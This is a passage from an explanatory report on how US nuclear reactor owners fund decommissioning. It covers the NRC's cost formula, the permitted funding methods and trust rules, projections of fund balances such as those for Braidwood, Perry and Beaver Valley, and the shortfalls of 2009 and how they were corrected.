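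|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decontamination, dismantling and soil | 381.0 | 81.0 | 170.1 | 87.8 | 90.3 | 87.3 |
| Waste packaging, transport and disposal | 121.3 | 278.6 | 121.7 | 302.1 | 60.2 | 222.8 |
| Project management | 376.7 | 50.0 | 228.0 | 54.2 | 161.5 | 61.0 |
| Insurance, taxes, fees and final survey | 39.7 | 4.4 | 55.2 | 4.8 | 11.8 | 0 |
| **Total** (rounded separately) | **918.5** | **414.0** | **575.2** | **449.0** | **323.8** | **371.1** |

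The formula amount was 45 percent of the decommissioning cost at Connecticut Yankee, 78 percent at Maine Yankee and 115 percent at Trojan. The study's text gives the gap at Connecticut Yankee as almost $300 million, but that figure is the result of subtracting a formula amount in 2010 dollars from spending in the dollars of earlier years. With both in 2010 dollars, the gap is about $504 million.

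At all three plants the formula allowed far too much for waste and far too little for management. Some of the contrast at Connecticut Yankee arises because its accounts recorded all of the main contractor's work between 1999 and 2003, including waste disposal, as decontamination. Trojan had no such contractor but shows the same pattern. Its dismantling costs were within about 4 percent of the formula's allowance, as one might expect, since the 1978 study had used Trojan as its model. Management cost more than two and a half times its allowance, and waste cost little more than a quarter of its allowance. These two errors partly cancelled out, so the formula's total was more accurate than its figures for management and waste.

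Connecticut Yankee was expensive to decommission mainly because it had a lot of contaminated soil and had to meet very strict cleanup standards. The owner also ended its main contract partway through and took over the work itself, and it spent about $30 million on litigation over the whole project. Some of these costs came from events that no formula could predict. The actual figure also doesn't exactly match the NRC's definition of decommissioning. It probably still includes some spent fuel costs, which the researchers put at up to $30 million, but the formula's estimate would be less than half of the total even without them. At Maine Yankee, the owner spent $59 million cleaning the site, partly to satisfy state and local rules stricter than the NRC's.

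The owners' total costs were higher still. Connecticut Yankee's owner spent a further $144.6 million on spent fuel and $51.8 million on restoring the site, which brought the total to about $1.11 billion. Maine Yankee's total, before counting money recovered from its former contractor, was about $777 million, including roughly $180 million for spent fuel and $22 million for restoration. Comparing the formula with these totals would make it look less accurate than it is. For example, it would cover only 37 percent of the total at Connecticut Yankee, but much of the difference would be for work that the NRC deliberately left out of the formula.

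A much larger comparison, the annual study by the investment consultant Callan (2021), covered 94 operating reactors and 14 closed ones. Site-specific estimates totaled more than $85 billion in 2020, compared with $44 billion under the formula. The same caution applies here, because many of the site-specific estimates include spent fuel management and site restoration. Callan assumed that the work needed to end the licence makes up 60 to 70 percent of the site-specific total, and concluded that the formula was roughly in line with that part.

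On Callan's assumption, the radiological work would cost between $51 billion and $60 billion, so the formula would cover about 74 to 86 percent of it. The shortfall is smaller than in the headline figures but still at least $7 billion. This result depends heavily on the share of the total cost assumed to be radiological, and the formula would cover less if that share were higher. Radiological work made up 82 percent of the recorded spending at Connecticut Yankee and 74 percent at Maine Yankee, although those shares will fall as both owners pay for storing spent fuel.

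### Why the NRC kept the formula

The NRC's inspector general warned in 2000 that the formula might be out of date and recommended that the agency reassess it. In a follow-up audit in February 2006, the inspector general found that the outdated formula had made funding shortfalls more likely, and asked the staff to update it in light of the site-specific estimates. In May 2006 the commissioners instead told the staff to review the formula "circa 2011", when more information on costs would be available, and to adjust it if necessary.

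The NRC hired Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for the review in 2009. Short and colleagues examined estimates for 27 reactors as well as the four completed projects. They found that the 1978 and 1980 studies predicted the volume of waste fairly well, but that most cost categories needed large changes. The allowances for project management, decontamination and removal, and insurance and regulation needed to rise by 100 to 250 percent, while the unit cost of waste disposal needed to fall by 50 to 75 percent. The team proposed a new formula with 2010 as its base year and new weights for labour, energy and burial.

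NRC staff applied both formulas to all 104 reactors. Leeds reported that the proposed formula gave amounts 6.8 percent higher on average for PWRs and 15.4 percent lower for BWRs. The staff concluded that the existing formula still gave a reasonable minimum, and in June 2013 they recommended no change.

Leeds argued that a much higher minimum could force some licensees to set aside more than they would need. Leeds also said that soil contamination and property taxes vary so much between sites that they belong in a site-specific estimate, and that the 2011 rule already required licensees to track underground contamination. This was a change of view, because staff had told a public meeting in 2011 that they were concerned that the formula left out these two costs. Nobody asked for a different formula at a further meeting in February 2013. Attendees included the Nuclear Energy Institute, which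 represents the industry, the reactor owner Entergy and the office of New York's attorney general. The institute later wrote to the NRC that no adjustment was needed.

The similar averages support the old formula less than they seem to. The laboratory meant its revised estimates to fall between the low end and the average of the costs it reviewed. A close match therefore suggests the old formula also produces estimates near the low end, as Leeds said. An average can also hide large errors for individual plants, as it would for Connecticut Yankee and Trojan.

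The staff's comparison also covers only one point in time. If the formula overstates waste disposal costs and understates labour and management costs, its total will stay close to actual costs only while the two errors offset each other. When burial charges fall, as they did at the Utah site before the 2025 reports, the waste component may become more accurate, but there is less excess to offset the underestimate of labour.

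The NRC had little evidence on final costs. Licensees do not have to disclose them once the operating licence has ended, and owners' accounts often mix radiological work with other costs. No large BWR had completed decommissioning, so the 15.4 percent reduction for that type was based only on estimates. The annual spending reports from closed reactors should provide better data, and GAO had suggested using them to test whether the formula covers the bulk of the cost. The 2025 funding reports still used the base amounts the NRC adopted in 1988.

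### New reactors without a table

The formula is even less useful for reactors that are neither PWRs nor BWRs. Leeds accepted in 2013 that small modular reactors, which would be built largely in factories, might require changes to the table of base amounts. The NRC's 2024 proposal for Part 53, a licensing route for reactors of any technology, left out the table. Each licensee would instead estimate the cost of decommissioning its own plant and adjust the estimate every year. The final rule keeps the requirement to report every two years.

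Replacing the table with individual estimates implies that a funding report needs a required amount but not a universal formula. A detailed estimate can supply that amount from the start of a plant's life, although Borchardt had argued that such early precision was not worth having. This does not show that the table is wrong for large water-cooled reactors, and the NRC still lets their owners use it.

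Under the table, an owner cannot lower its target by making optimistic assumptions about its own plant, and anyone can recalculate the target from a few published numbers. The NRC gives up both advantages under the newer approach, in which the licensee estimates the cost itself and reports whether its fund is on course to meet it. The NRC therefore has to examine the estimate as closely as the fund. For the first reactors of a new design, its reviewers will have no completed projects to compare the estimate with, much as the laboratory had none for large reactors in 1978.

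## How the money is set aside and projected to shutdown

A licensee must show how it will pay the required amount. According to the NRC's *Draft Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 50 Decommissioning*, it must have a funding method in place before the reactor starts operating, but some methods then allow it decades to accumulate the money. A funding status report therefore relies on both the recorded current balance and a projected balance at shutdown. The projection depends on assumptions about future deposits and investment returns.

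### The permitted methods

Section 50.75, the NRC's *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*, permits the following methods, alone or in combination:

| Method | How it works | Which power reactor licensees may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Prepayment | The licensee deposits enough money before the reactor starts operating, or before a licence transfer | Any |
| External sinking fund | The licensee makes periodic deposits over the reactor's life | As the only method, those that recover the full cost through regulated rates or a non-bypassable charge |
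| Surety bond, letter of credit or insurance | A third party promises to pay into a decommissioning trust | Any |
| Parent company guarantee | The parent promises to pay | Those whose parent passes a financial test |
| Licensee's own guarantee | The licensee promises to pay | Those that pass a financial test and have no parent with majority voting control |
| Statement of intent | A government licensee gives a cost estimate and undertakes to obtain the money when necessary | Federal licensees |
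| Customer contracts | Electricity buyers promise to pay the share that the licensee has not yet collected | Those whose contracts the NRC accepts |

The NRC can also accept another arrangement if it finds the assurance equivalent.

Prepayment and sinking funds place money with a trustee. The other methods are promises to pay, and the NRC sets conditions to guard against their failure. A company in financial trouble might be unable to renew its surety bond, so the bond must either have no end date or renew automatically. The issuer must give at least 90 days' notice before withdrawing. If the licensee does not find an acceptable replacement within 30 days of the notice, the issuer must pay the full amount into the trust before the bond expires, without anyone having to prove that the licensee has defaulted.

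A parent company guarantee has no outside issuer behind it. The financial test, which is in an appendix to a different part of the NRC's regulations, is meant to establish that the parent could afford to pay. But a parent that passes can weaken later, and a group of companies can move assets between its members. The NRC addressed the second risk when Vistra, a merchant power company, bought the owner of the Beaver Valley, Davis-Besse and Perry plants. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, from September 2023, added a licence condition that requires Vistra's operating company to send the NRC a copy of any application to transfer power facilities worth more than 10 percent of its net utility plant to its parent or an affiliate. The condition gives the NRC notice of a proposed transfer but no power to block it.

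For a customer contract to count as decommissioning assurance, the buyers must have to pay even when the reactor is not running, and all the proceeds must go into a sinking fund. The NRC may examine the buyers' finances as well as the contract. An ordinary agreement to buy electricity would not qualify. Meta, for example, will start buying power from Vistra's nuclear plants in late 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Meta-Vistra deal*. These long-term sales may make the plants more profitable, but they would count as assurance only if Meta had also promised to pay for decommissioning.

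### Why merchant plants face stricter rules

The main difference between owners is whether they can count future deposits to the sinking fund. A rate-regulated utility can, and the NRC assumes that municipalities, rural cooperatives and other public bodies that set their own rates can too. A merchant plant's deposits would have to come out of its profits, so its owner must cover whatever is not yet in the fund with a guarantee or similar assurance.

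How Vistra's plants can fund decommissioning depends on where the money comes from. In its 2023 review of operating finances, the NRC judged the owners of Comanche Peak in Texas and the three former Energy Harbor plants by the standards for merchant companies. But Comanche Peak's owner could rely on a sinking fund alone, because Texas electricity customers pay a non-bypassable charge towards decommissioning. The state's utility commission approved the arrangement, and the owner must give it a new cost study and funding analysis at least every five years. The former Energy Harbor plants had no such charge and relied on prepayment. For Beaver Valley Unit 1, where the prepaid fund was too small, the owner had also bought a $61 million surety bond.

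A merchant owner must therefore provide the money, or get someone to guarantee it, much earlier than a regulated utility. This costs the owner more, but it protects against a shortfall if the plant closes because it is losing money and the owner has nothing left to deposit.

### How the trust keeps the money separate

A prepaid or sinking fund must be kept in an account separate from the licensee's assets and outside the administrative control of the licensee, its subsidiaries and its affiliates. The agreement must be in writing, and the fund must stay in the United States with a government agency or an institution whose trust business a government agency regulates. Section 50.75 protects the fund from creditors indirectly, without mentioning them, by keeping the money out of the assets that the licensee owns and could pledge or spend.

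For merchant plants, the NRC also regulates how the trustee invests the money. The trust may not buy securities of the licensee, of any other owner or operator of a nuclear power reactor, or of their affiliates. It also may not buy a mutual fund that has at least half its money in such companies. It may buy index funds and other broad funds, provided that no more than 10 percent of the trust is indirectly invested in nuclear owners. Without these limits, a trust could hold shares in its own licensee and lose much of its value if the licensee went bankrupt. The wider ban on nuclear owners limits the trust's losses if an accident or a change in regulation hurts the whole industry.

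The licensee and its affiliates may not act as investment manager or direct individual investments, unless the fund tracks a market index. Whoever invests the money must meet the standard of care that a regulator has set or, if no standard has been set, act as a prudent investor would. The owner must give the NRC 30 working days' notice before materially changing the trust agreement, and cannot make the change if the NRC objects in writing.

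The same notice period applies to withdrawals before decommissioning, except those for ordinary expenses such as taxes and trustee's fees. This rule covers regulated utilities too. Until decommissioning is complete, the trust may use its money only for decommissioning, its own running costs or a transfer to another approved form of assurance.

The NRC at first wanted to apply all these terms to every licensee. The agency recorded about 280 comments from 34 commenters, half of them licensees, in the Federal Register notice of its final rule, published in December 2002. One of the most frequent objections was that state or federal regulators already oversaw the trusts of regulated utilities. Commenters added that no reactor licensee had yet lacked the money to decommission safely, so the NRC was asking licensees to spend money on a problem that had never occurred. Others argued that the tax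 rules for decommissioning funds already provided enough protection.

The NRC accepted the first objection and limited most of the terms to plants without rate regulation. It rejected the tax argument because tax rules mainly govern how the government taxes a fund and may not ensure that the money is used for safety. It also kept the requirement that all owners give notice of early withdrawals, because a regulated owner might withdraw money without its rate regulator's knowledge. The compromise was sensible because early withdrawals are rare, so giving notice adds little work for regulated owners, and money that leaves a trust before shutdown may be hard to recover.

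Comanche Peak is a limited test of whether the separation survives a bankruptcy. Luminant Generation, which supplies the plant's managers and technical staff, went through bankruptcy and a related licence transfer before the 2023 review. The NRC then found that the plant's trusts held more than the minimum. By the end of 2024 they held about $1.1 billion for each reactor, against a minimum of $416.5 million. The bankruptcy evidently did not leave the trusts empty. A court decision against creditors who had tried to reach the money would be stronger evidence. Customers were also still paying into the funds, which could have made up for a loss.

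### Projecting a fund to shutdown

A fund that is still growing needs a projection before anyone can compare it with the required amount. For a licensee with n years left before shutdown, the calculation is:

**projected balance = current balance × 1.02ⁿ + future deposits and their growth**

The 1.02 reflects the NRC's normal limit of 2 percent a year on the real rate of return. If decommissioning costs rise by 3 percent a year, the fund must earn about 5 percent to get a real return of 2 percent. Using real returns lets the NRC state both the projection and the required amount in current dollars, without forecasting inflation decades ahead. A licensee may assume more than 2 percent only if its rate-setting authority has specifically authorised a higher rate.

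Braidwood Unit 1 in Illinois is a simple case. Its fund held $497.6 million at the end of 2024, which was $61.3 million less than its minimum of $558.8 million. The reactor's licence runs until October 2046, or about 21.8 years later. Growth at 2 percent gives:

$497.6 million × 1.02^21.8 = about $766 million

The NRC's table for the 2025 reports gives a projection of $769.7 million, a difference of about half a percent. On either figure, the fund exceeds the minimum by more than $200 million without new deposits. A real return of about 0.5 percent a year, rather than the full 2 percent, would be enough for Braidwood 1 to reach the minimum by 2046.

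Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia, licensed until August 2062, passes instead because of expected future deposits. Its fund held $38.6 million, about 7 percent of its $549.4 million minimum. At 2 percent growth, that would become roughly $81 million by 2062, but the NRC projects $995.8 million. The remaining $915 million or so has to come from future deposits and the earnings on them. If the deposits were equal in real terms and earned 2 percent, they would be about $16.5 million a year. Around half that would be enough to reach the minimum.

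A merchant owner with the same balance could not meet the funding requirement with planned deposits alone. It would have to guarantee the shortfall or deposit far more now, even though the reactor would cost the same to dismantle.

By a count of the rows in the NRC's table, 70 of the 94 operating reactors already had at least their required amount at the end of 2024. Another 22 had less but were projected to reach it before shutdown, through growth, deposits or other assurance. The last two, Perry and Beaver Valley 1, were projected to still be below the required amount at shutdown. The NRC nevertheless judged both adequately funded because, as Kock explains, staff also consider how quickly the licensee will withdraw the money and how much the remainder will earn.

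### Perry and the first seven years after shutdown

Perry, a boiling water reactor in Ohio, had an expected shutdown date of March 2026 when its owner reported. Its fund of $635.6 million had little time to grow, and the NRC projected it would reach $651.7 million by shutdown, $45.1 million below the minimum of $696.9 million.

But a licensee does not spend the whole amount on the day the reactor closes. The seven-year credit allows for this by counting both the spending and the earnings of that period. Suppose that Perry's owner spent $696.9 million in seven equal yearly payments, while the money still in the fund earned 2 percent. The balance it would need at shutdown depends on when it made each payment:

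| Time of each yearly payment | Balance needed at shutdown | Projected balance compared with need |
|---|---|---|
| End of the year | $644.3 million | $7.4 million more |
| Middle of the year | $650.7 million | $1.0 million more |
| Start of the year | $657.2 million | $5.5 million less |

Under the two later schedules, the seven-year credit is enough to explain why the NRC found no shortfall, but the margin is so small that a different assumption about payment dates can reverse the result.

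Perry may have passed on the basis of a site-specific cost estimate. Its owner sent the NRC one with its March 2021 funding report, and the NRC's 2023 evaluation found that the trust held more than the estimated cost of completing the work. The 2025 table instead compares the fund with the formula amount. Outsiders have found the NRC's reasoning hard to follow before. The Environmental Law & Policy Center, an advocacy group, asked for the records behind the NRC's 2023 findings on Perry and Davis-Besse in its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2024). The table gives a balance and a target but no spending schedule, so readers can't use it to check a decision as close as Perry's.

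Perry's position has since improved without any new deposit. In July 2025 the NRC renewed the reactor's licence for 20 years, to 7 November 2046. At 2 percent a year, the balance at the end of 2024 would grow to about $980 million by then, turning the gap in the earlier projection into a large surplus.

### Beaver Valley 1 and growth during storage

Beaver Valley Unit 1 had a much larger gap. Its fund was projected to hold $414.9 million at shutdown in January 2036, but its site-specific cost estimate was $921.0 million. The projection was cautious, since the balance of $359.8 million would reach about $448 million by then at a full 2 percent a year. It apparently reflects slower growth or some spending before shutdown.

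The longer credit for a site-specific estimate that includes SAFSTOR can make up a gap of this size. Over 50 years of storage, each dollar left untouched would grow to $2.69 in real terms.

Beaver Valley 1 relied heavily on projected earnings. At the end of 2022, its fund held $288.1 million and its site-specific cost estimate was $872.6 million, according to the NRC's *2023 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Operating Power Reactor Licensees*. Projected earnings covered most of the difference, so the NRC accepted a surety bond of only $61 million for the remaining shortfall.

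Suppose, for example, that the owner stores the plant for 50 years, pays the same amount each year to guard and maintain it, and spends the rest of the $921.0 million at the end. With a 2 percent return, the projected $414.9 million would be enough if storage cost no more than about $5.7 million a year. At $10 million a year, the owner would need about $56 million more at shutdown, which a bond like the one from 2023 would cover. The owner's actual schedule will differ, but under any schedule, longer storage gives the fund more time to grow and also adds storage costs.

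The rate of return matters even more. At 1 percent a year instead of 2, Beaver Valley 1's owner would need $560 million at shutdown even if storage were free, and the projected fund would be $145 million too small. Whether that fund is adequate is therefore a judgement about investment returns over most of a century. Braidwood 1 would still pass at 1 percent, because its fund needs only modest growth over 22 years.

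### Testing the 2 percent assumption

A 2 percent average can be reasonable over the long run and still be badly wrong over two or three years. In 2022, the S&P 500 index of US shares lost 18.11 percent and a broad index of US bonds lost 13 percent, according to the *Peach Bottom Decommissioning Presubmittal Public Meeting Summary* published by TMIA, a local campaign group. Shares and bonds fell together, so a fund could not avoid losses by dividing its money between them, and decommissioning costs were rising at the same time.

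The following table shows the effect by comparing three funds before and after that year, each as a percentage of its reactor's required amount. The 2020 figures come from the NRC's *2021 Decommissioning Funding Status Report Table 1*, and the later ones come from the next two reports.

| Reactor | End of 2020 | End of 2022 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas Nuclear One 2 | 115% | 98% | 137% |
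| Beaver Valley 2 | 82% | 68% | 88% |
| Beaver Valley 1 | 40% | 33% | 39% |

Beaver Valley 2's fund fell from 82 percent of its required amount to 68 percent in two years. With no deposits or withdrawals and a real return of 2 percent a year, it would have risen to about 85 percent. All three funds ended 2022 about a fifth below where steady 2 percent growth would have put them, because their balances fell by 5 to 8 percent while the required amounts rose by 11 or 12 percent.

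By the end of 2024, the Arkansas fund was well ahead of the 2 percent path and Beaver Valley 2 was only just behind it. Beaver Valley 1, which depended most on future earnings, was still about 9 percent behind. These percentages reflect any deposits and withdrawals as well as investment returns. The recovery was also partly due to a fall in the minimum amounts for the first two reactors between 2022 and 2024. Three reactors are too few to establish whether 2 percent is the right rate, but they show how far a fund can be from its projected path when a report is due.

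The same loss matters more to some licensees than to others. Braidwood 1 could lose about 27 percent of its fund at once and still reach its minimum by 2046 with 2 percent growth afterwards. Perry had almost no margin before its licence renewal. A real loss of 17 percent just before shutdown would have left it about $110 million short, even with the seven-year credit and payments in the middle of each year.

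### When a reactor closes early

Projections also assume that the reactor runs until its expected shutdown date. If Braidwood 1 had closed at the end of 2024, its fund would have lost nearly 22 years of growth. With the seven-year credit, the fund would have been roughly $20 million short. If the closure had come right after a 17 percent loss, the shortfall would have been more than $100 million. An unprofitable plant might well close during a recession, so an early closure and a fund loss could happen together.

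Vogtle 3 would have been in a far worse position if it had closed on the same date. It would have needed about $470 million more, because nearly all the deposits had yet to be made. Its owners might be able to keep collecting the money from customers after closure. For a merchant plant, the guarantee that supplements the sinking fund is meant to cover such a shortfall, but its value would depend on the guarantor's finances at the time.

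Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania shows how storage can help a fund cover its costs after an early closure. Its owner, Constellation (then Exelon Generation), began decommissioning in September 2019 and planned to keep the plant in storage until 2079, as ExchangeMonitor's *Constellation turns in latest cost estimate for Three Mile Island* reported. At the end of 2024, the fund held $633.1 million against an estimated cost of $892.2 million, according to the NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report Table 2*. If the owner spent nothing, 2 percent annual growth would close this gap in a little over 17 years. The estimate allowed for 57 more years, so decades of further growth could help pay for storage. Constellation has since made plans to restart the reactor.

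Restarts and licence renewals have become more common as the economics of nuclear power have improved. NISA Investment Advisors' *2024 NDT Survey* (2025), a study of decommissioning trusts, notes that its earlier editions reported several plants closing because they were not economically viable. The new edition counted 12 reactors with permission to run for 80 years and 13 more under review. Twenty extra years of growth at 2 percent would increase a fund by almost half in real terms, so the current projections look conservative for reactors that renew. But the extra growth depends on the plant staying open, and a licence doesn't require its owner to keep operating it.

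### The proposal to ease longer timelines

The NRC may also make it easier to extend the period after shutdown, under a rule it proposed on 1 September 2026 (NRC, 2026). Power reactor licensees would still have to finish decommissioning within 60 years unless they obtained a longer schedule, according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes rule for decommissioning timelines, groundwater protection* (2026). The 60-year limit dates from 1988, when the NRC allowed 50 years for radioactivity to decay and 10 for dismantling. It said it would consider a longer period only where necessary to protect public health and safety.

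The proposal would broaden the acceptable reasons for an extension. It would also remove the requirement to show that an extension would not harm public health and safety, and limit the NRC's review to what matters most for safety. The agency argues that rigid deadlines can lead to premature licence terminations and unnecessary paperwork. It expects each avoided exemption request to save the industry $5,920 and the NRC $39,500. Its general policy is still that licensees should finish decommissioning as soon as practical.

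None of this changes the 2 percent limit, but a longer schedule would let licensees whose site-specific estimates include storage take credit for more years of growth, which could reduce the amount they need at shutdown. For example, if a licensee had to pay the $921.0 million estimated for Beaver Valley 1 all at once, 60 years after shutdown, it would need about $281 million on the day the reactor closed, ignoring storage costs. If it could wait 80 years, it would need about $189 million.

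Another 20 years of guarded storage, at $5 million a year, would add about $25 million to the amount needed at shutdown, offsetting only part of that $92 million reduction. The delay would still lower the amount needed unless storage cost more than about $18 million a year. A licensee with a weak fund would therefore have a financial reason to ask for more time, and the NRC would be accepting more years of projected growth in place of money. If returns fell below 2 percent, or the owner failed during the added decades, the delay could leave a larger gap than the one it appeared to close.

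The newer licensing route, Part 53, already makes the longer credit widely available. Under its rules, as copied by CustomsMobile, a licensee that has prepaid on a site-specific estimate can count earnings of up to 2 percent a year until its licence ends. Part 53 has no formula amount, so the length of the decommissioning schedule could affect the required funding of every reactor licensed under it. Existing reactors that certify only the formula amount would gain nothing from a longer schedule, since their credit stops seven years after shutdown.

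## The shortfalls the reports exposed and how they were corrected

The reports due in March 2009 gave fund balances for the end of 2008, a year in which the S&P 500 fell by 38.6 percent. Eric Leeds, who headed the NRC office that reviewed the reports, told the commissioners in *2009 Summary of Decommissioning Funding Status Reports for Nuclear Power Reactors* (Leeds, 2009) that 27 of the 104 operating reactors did not have adequate funding assurance. Their shortfalls ranged from $500,000 to $199 million and totaled more than $2.4 billion.

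### Which reactors fell short in 2009

At the end of 2008 the funds held about $31.3 billion, or 67 percent of the combined minimum for all operating reactors, down from $35.8 billion, or 84 percent, two years earlier. Only 14 reactors held their full minimum, and another 63 passed by counting permitted growth, guarantees or future deposits. The other 27 were still short after the staff counted everything the rules allowed.

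Six owners accounted for all of them:

| Owner | Reactors short | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Exelon | 8 | $1,142 million |
| Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) | 6 | $633 million |
| Entergy | 5 | $348 million |
| FPL Energy | 3 | $137 million |
| Constellation | 4 | $86.5 million |
| FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary | 1 | $67 million |

Some accounts of the same review give the number of reactors as 26 or 18. The figure of 26 leaves out Limerick Unit 1 in Pennsylvania, whose licensee had sent a plan to cover the shortfall with its report. The staff accepted the plan, so Leeds counted Limerick 1 as short on 31 December 2008 but adequately funded by 30 September 2009. The figure of 18 covers only merchant plants and plants with both merchant and utility owners. Leeds described the 18 as half of 36 such plants, but his table lists 37.

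That table shows how much depended on the type of owner:

| Type of owner | Reactors | Short | Share short | Average fall in the fund since 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 67 | 9 | 13% | 11% |
| Merchant | 28 | 16 | 57% | 18% |
| Mixed | 9 | 2 | 22% | 15% |
| All | 104 | 27 | 26% | 13% |

Merchant plants were more than four times as likely as utility plants to have a shortfall. Their funds had fallen further, probably in part because many merchant owners had paid in advance and stopped making deposits, while utilities were still making them. Utilities could also count future deposits toward the required amount.

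Access to ratepayers did not always prevent a shortfall. TVA, a public utility that sets its own rates, owned six of the nine utility reactors that were short, while only three of the other 61 were. TVA could have charged its customers more for decommissioning without a state commission's approval, so its shortfall came at least partly from its own decisions about how much to collect.

### Why the funds were too small

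The falling market was the most obvious cause of the shortfalls. Leeds cited figures from Duff and Phelps, an investment manager for decommissioning trusts, which treated 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds as the typical mix. That mix lost 22.1 percent in the year to December 2008, and the trusts lost about 20.3 percent. Holding bonds therefore limited the trusts' losses to roughly half of the fall in share prices.

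The minimum amounts were also rising. Leeds's percentages imply that the combined minimum grew from about $42.6 billion to $46.7 billion in two years. If it had stayed the same, the funds at the end of 2008 would have covered about 73 percent of it instead of 67 percent. The rising minimum explains about a third of the fall from 84 to 67 percent, and the smaller balances explain the rest.

Those balances would have been larger if licensees had kept up their earlier deposits. Duff and Phelps found that deposits had averaged $1.5 billion a year before 2003 but had fallen to about $562 million in 2008. Some of this decline was harmless, because merchant companies that bought reactors had often topped up the funds at the time of sale and so had less left to pay. Licence renewals also gave utilities 20 more years to collect the same amount, which reduced each year's payment.

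Leeds added that when share prices rose, licensees paid in less because their funds appeared to be on course without the money. This left the funds with less of a cushion when prices fell. If deposits in 2007 were about as low as in 2008, paying in at the old rate would have added roughly $1.9 billion over the two years, compared with a fall in balances of $4.5 billion. The $1.9 billion is an upper estimate for operating reactors, because the deposit figures include some closed plants.

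Boger (2011), in *NRC Decommissioning Funding Workshop*, compared the 2009 reports with those of 2003, which also followed a market crash. In 2003, after the market had fallen 23 percent since the previous reports, nine reactors were short of funds, and all nine closed their gaps within a year. In 2009, after a 30 percent fall, 27 were short, and six still had gaps a year later. Leeds thought larger deposits in the earlier period might explain why the funds had withstood the first crash. That is plausible, but the second market fall was also deeper, and two crashes are too few to separate the effects.

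### How the NRC and the industry responded

In a public statement on 18 June 2009, *Decommissioning Funding Assurance*, the NRC said its analysis disregarded "unsupported hopes for better market performance" and any licence renewals it had not yet granted. The NRC was prepared to require additional contributions or another acceptable form of assurance if it found a possible shortfall.

The staff first telephoned the licensees of the 26 reactors that still had shortfalls, explained how they had calculated them, checked the amounts and agreed dates for corrective plans. The NRC had received every plan by 4 September. Several needed more work because the staff and the licensees still disagreed about the size of a shortfall or whether the licensee could use an estimate that included SAFSTOR.

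The NRC held a meeting on 20 August because of public interest in the shortfalls. Staff explained the review and took questions about the reports and a new draft guide on funding. Leeds recorded that the meeting did not change the agency's approach.

The draft guide was more contentious. It called for merchant licensees to correct a shortfall within three months of the end of the year in which it arose, and in any case by the end of the following year. Existing guidance allowed merchant plants two years and regulated utilities six. Leslie Kass, a director at the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, set out its objections in a letter of 10 September. Kass (2009), in *Revision to Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1229*, argued that the regulation required licensees to recalculate the amount every year but not to fill any gap every year. The NRC had considered and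 rejected annual corrections in 2002, so she thought it could not now impose them by reinterpreting the same words in a guide.

Her economic argument relied on the gains of well over $300 million that the underfunded merchant plants' funds had made between December and July 2009, without any action by the owners or the NRC. If the owners had instead bought $300 million in letters of credit in March, Kass estimated that these would have cost about $12 million a year. A parent company guarantee for the same amount would have required $1.8 billion in assets to back it. Owners who deposited cash could not have withdrawn it from the trust, even if market gains later made it unnecessary. She also warned that a short deadline might tempt licensees to take more investment risk in the hope of recovering quickly.

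The example understates the problem. Merchant and mixed-ownership plants were short by more than $1.4 billion, so a gain of $300 million would have left most of the gap open, even with future growth on the money. Kass's cost figures also look high beside later evidence. The NRC's *Notice of Workshop with Stakeholders to Solicit Comments* (2010) estimated that covering all 27 shortfalls with some form of guarantee would cost at most $27 million after tax, and nothing if the parent companies guaranteed the full amounts. At the workshop in March 2011, Exelon said that it had issued $219 million in parent guarantees the previous year and had incurred no direct or indirect costs.

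Four industry bodies and companies opposed the draft guide, and nobody wrote in support of it. In October 2010 the commissioners gave merchant licensees two years after reporting a shortfall to correct it, and gave utilities five. A utility with a shortfall would also have to tell its rate regulator and ask for a review within a year. The NRC issued the guide with these periods in October 2011. The deadline for merchant plants therefore stayed the same length, while the deadline for utilities fell from six years to five.

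The correction periods start at the report, which can come long after the loss. If a licensee first reported a January 2025 loss in March 2027, it would have until March 2029 to correct any remaining shortfall if it were a merchant owner, or until 2032 if it were a regulated utility.

In December 2009 Sherwood Martinelli, a member of the public, petitioned the NRC for a much stricter rule that would make licensees report every year and deposit more money within 90 days of noting a shortage. In October 2011 the commissioners acted on the staff's proposal to deny the petition. Three approved the proposal, while Chairman Jaczko and Commissioner Magwood approved only part of it, according to the voting record in the NRC's *Denial of Petition for Rulemaking* (2011).

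### What closed the gaps

By the end of 2010 the funds held $40.4 billion, $9.1 billion more than two years before. Most of the increase must have come from investment gains. At the 2008 rate, deposits would have supplied only about $1.1 billion of it. Even if licensees had returned to depositing $1.5 billion a year, deposits would have supplied $3 billion, about a third of the increase.

The best-documented case of new money is Limerick 1. The NRC quickly accepted the reactor's plan in 2009, but the shortfall lasted for at least two years and was still unresolved in October 2011. According to *Summary Findings Resulting from the Staff Review of the 2013 Decommissioning Funding* (Leeds, 2013), the licensee eventually closed it with a parent company guarantee and rate relief, meaning permission to collect more from electricity customers.

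Exelon also used guarantees at three reactors in Illinois: $69 million for Braidwood Unit 1, $63 million for Braidwood Unit 2 and $87 million for Byron Unit 2 (Exelon, 2011). The $219 million total is less than a fifth of the company's 2008 shortfall, so Exelon must have closed most of the gap in other ways.

One way to correct a shortfall was to change the calculation. Exelon based its 2011 figures for some reactors on the NRC's formula and for others on site-specific estimates, and said it had not decided how to decommission any of them. It later found an error in the site-specific calculations and sent the NRC an amended report covering seven operating reactors. The corrected figures showed adequate funding at six and a shortfall at Byron 2, despite the earlier guarantee.

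Switching to an estimate that counts the fund's growth during SAFSTOR can be a legitimate way to close a gap, since the owner may intend to leave the plant in storage. But the switch adds no money to the fund, and Exelon could still choose a different decommissioning method later, as long as it met the NRC's funding rules.

Licence renewals also gave the funds more time to grow. Kass counted 54 reactors with renewed licences in September 2009, 18 with applications under review and 24 more whose owners intended to apply. At the end of 2008, the average fund held 67 percent of its minimum. Another 20 years of growth at 2 percent would raise that to 99.6 percent without further deposits. The NRC gave credit only for renewals it had already approved, so owners could not use pending or planned applications to close a gap.

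The published totals are not enough to divide the whole $2.4 billion among these remedies, because several could apply to one reactor and a rising market reduced the amount that a guarantee or a longer schedule still had to cover. Still, the evidence suggests that new cash played a modest role.

### The results from 2011 to 2025

The following table gives the results that the NRC and trade publications reported for later cycles, with 2003 and 2009 for comparison. A dash marks a missing figure.

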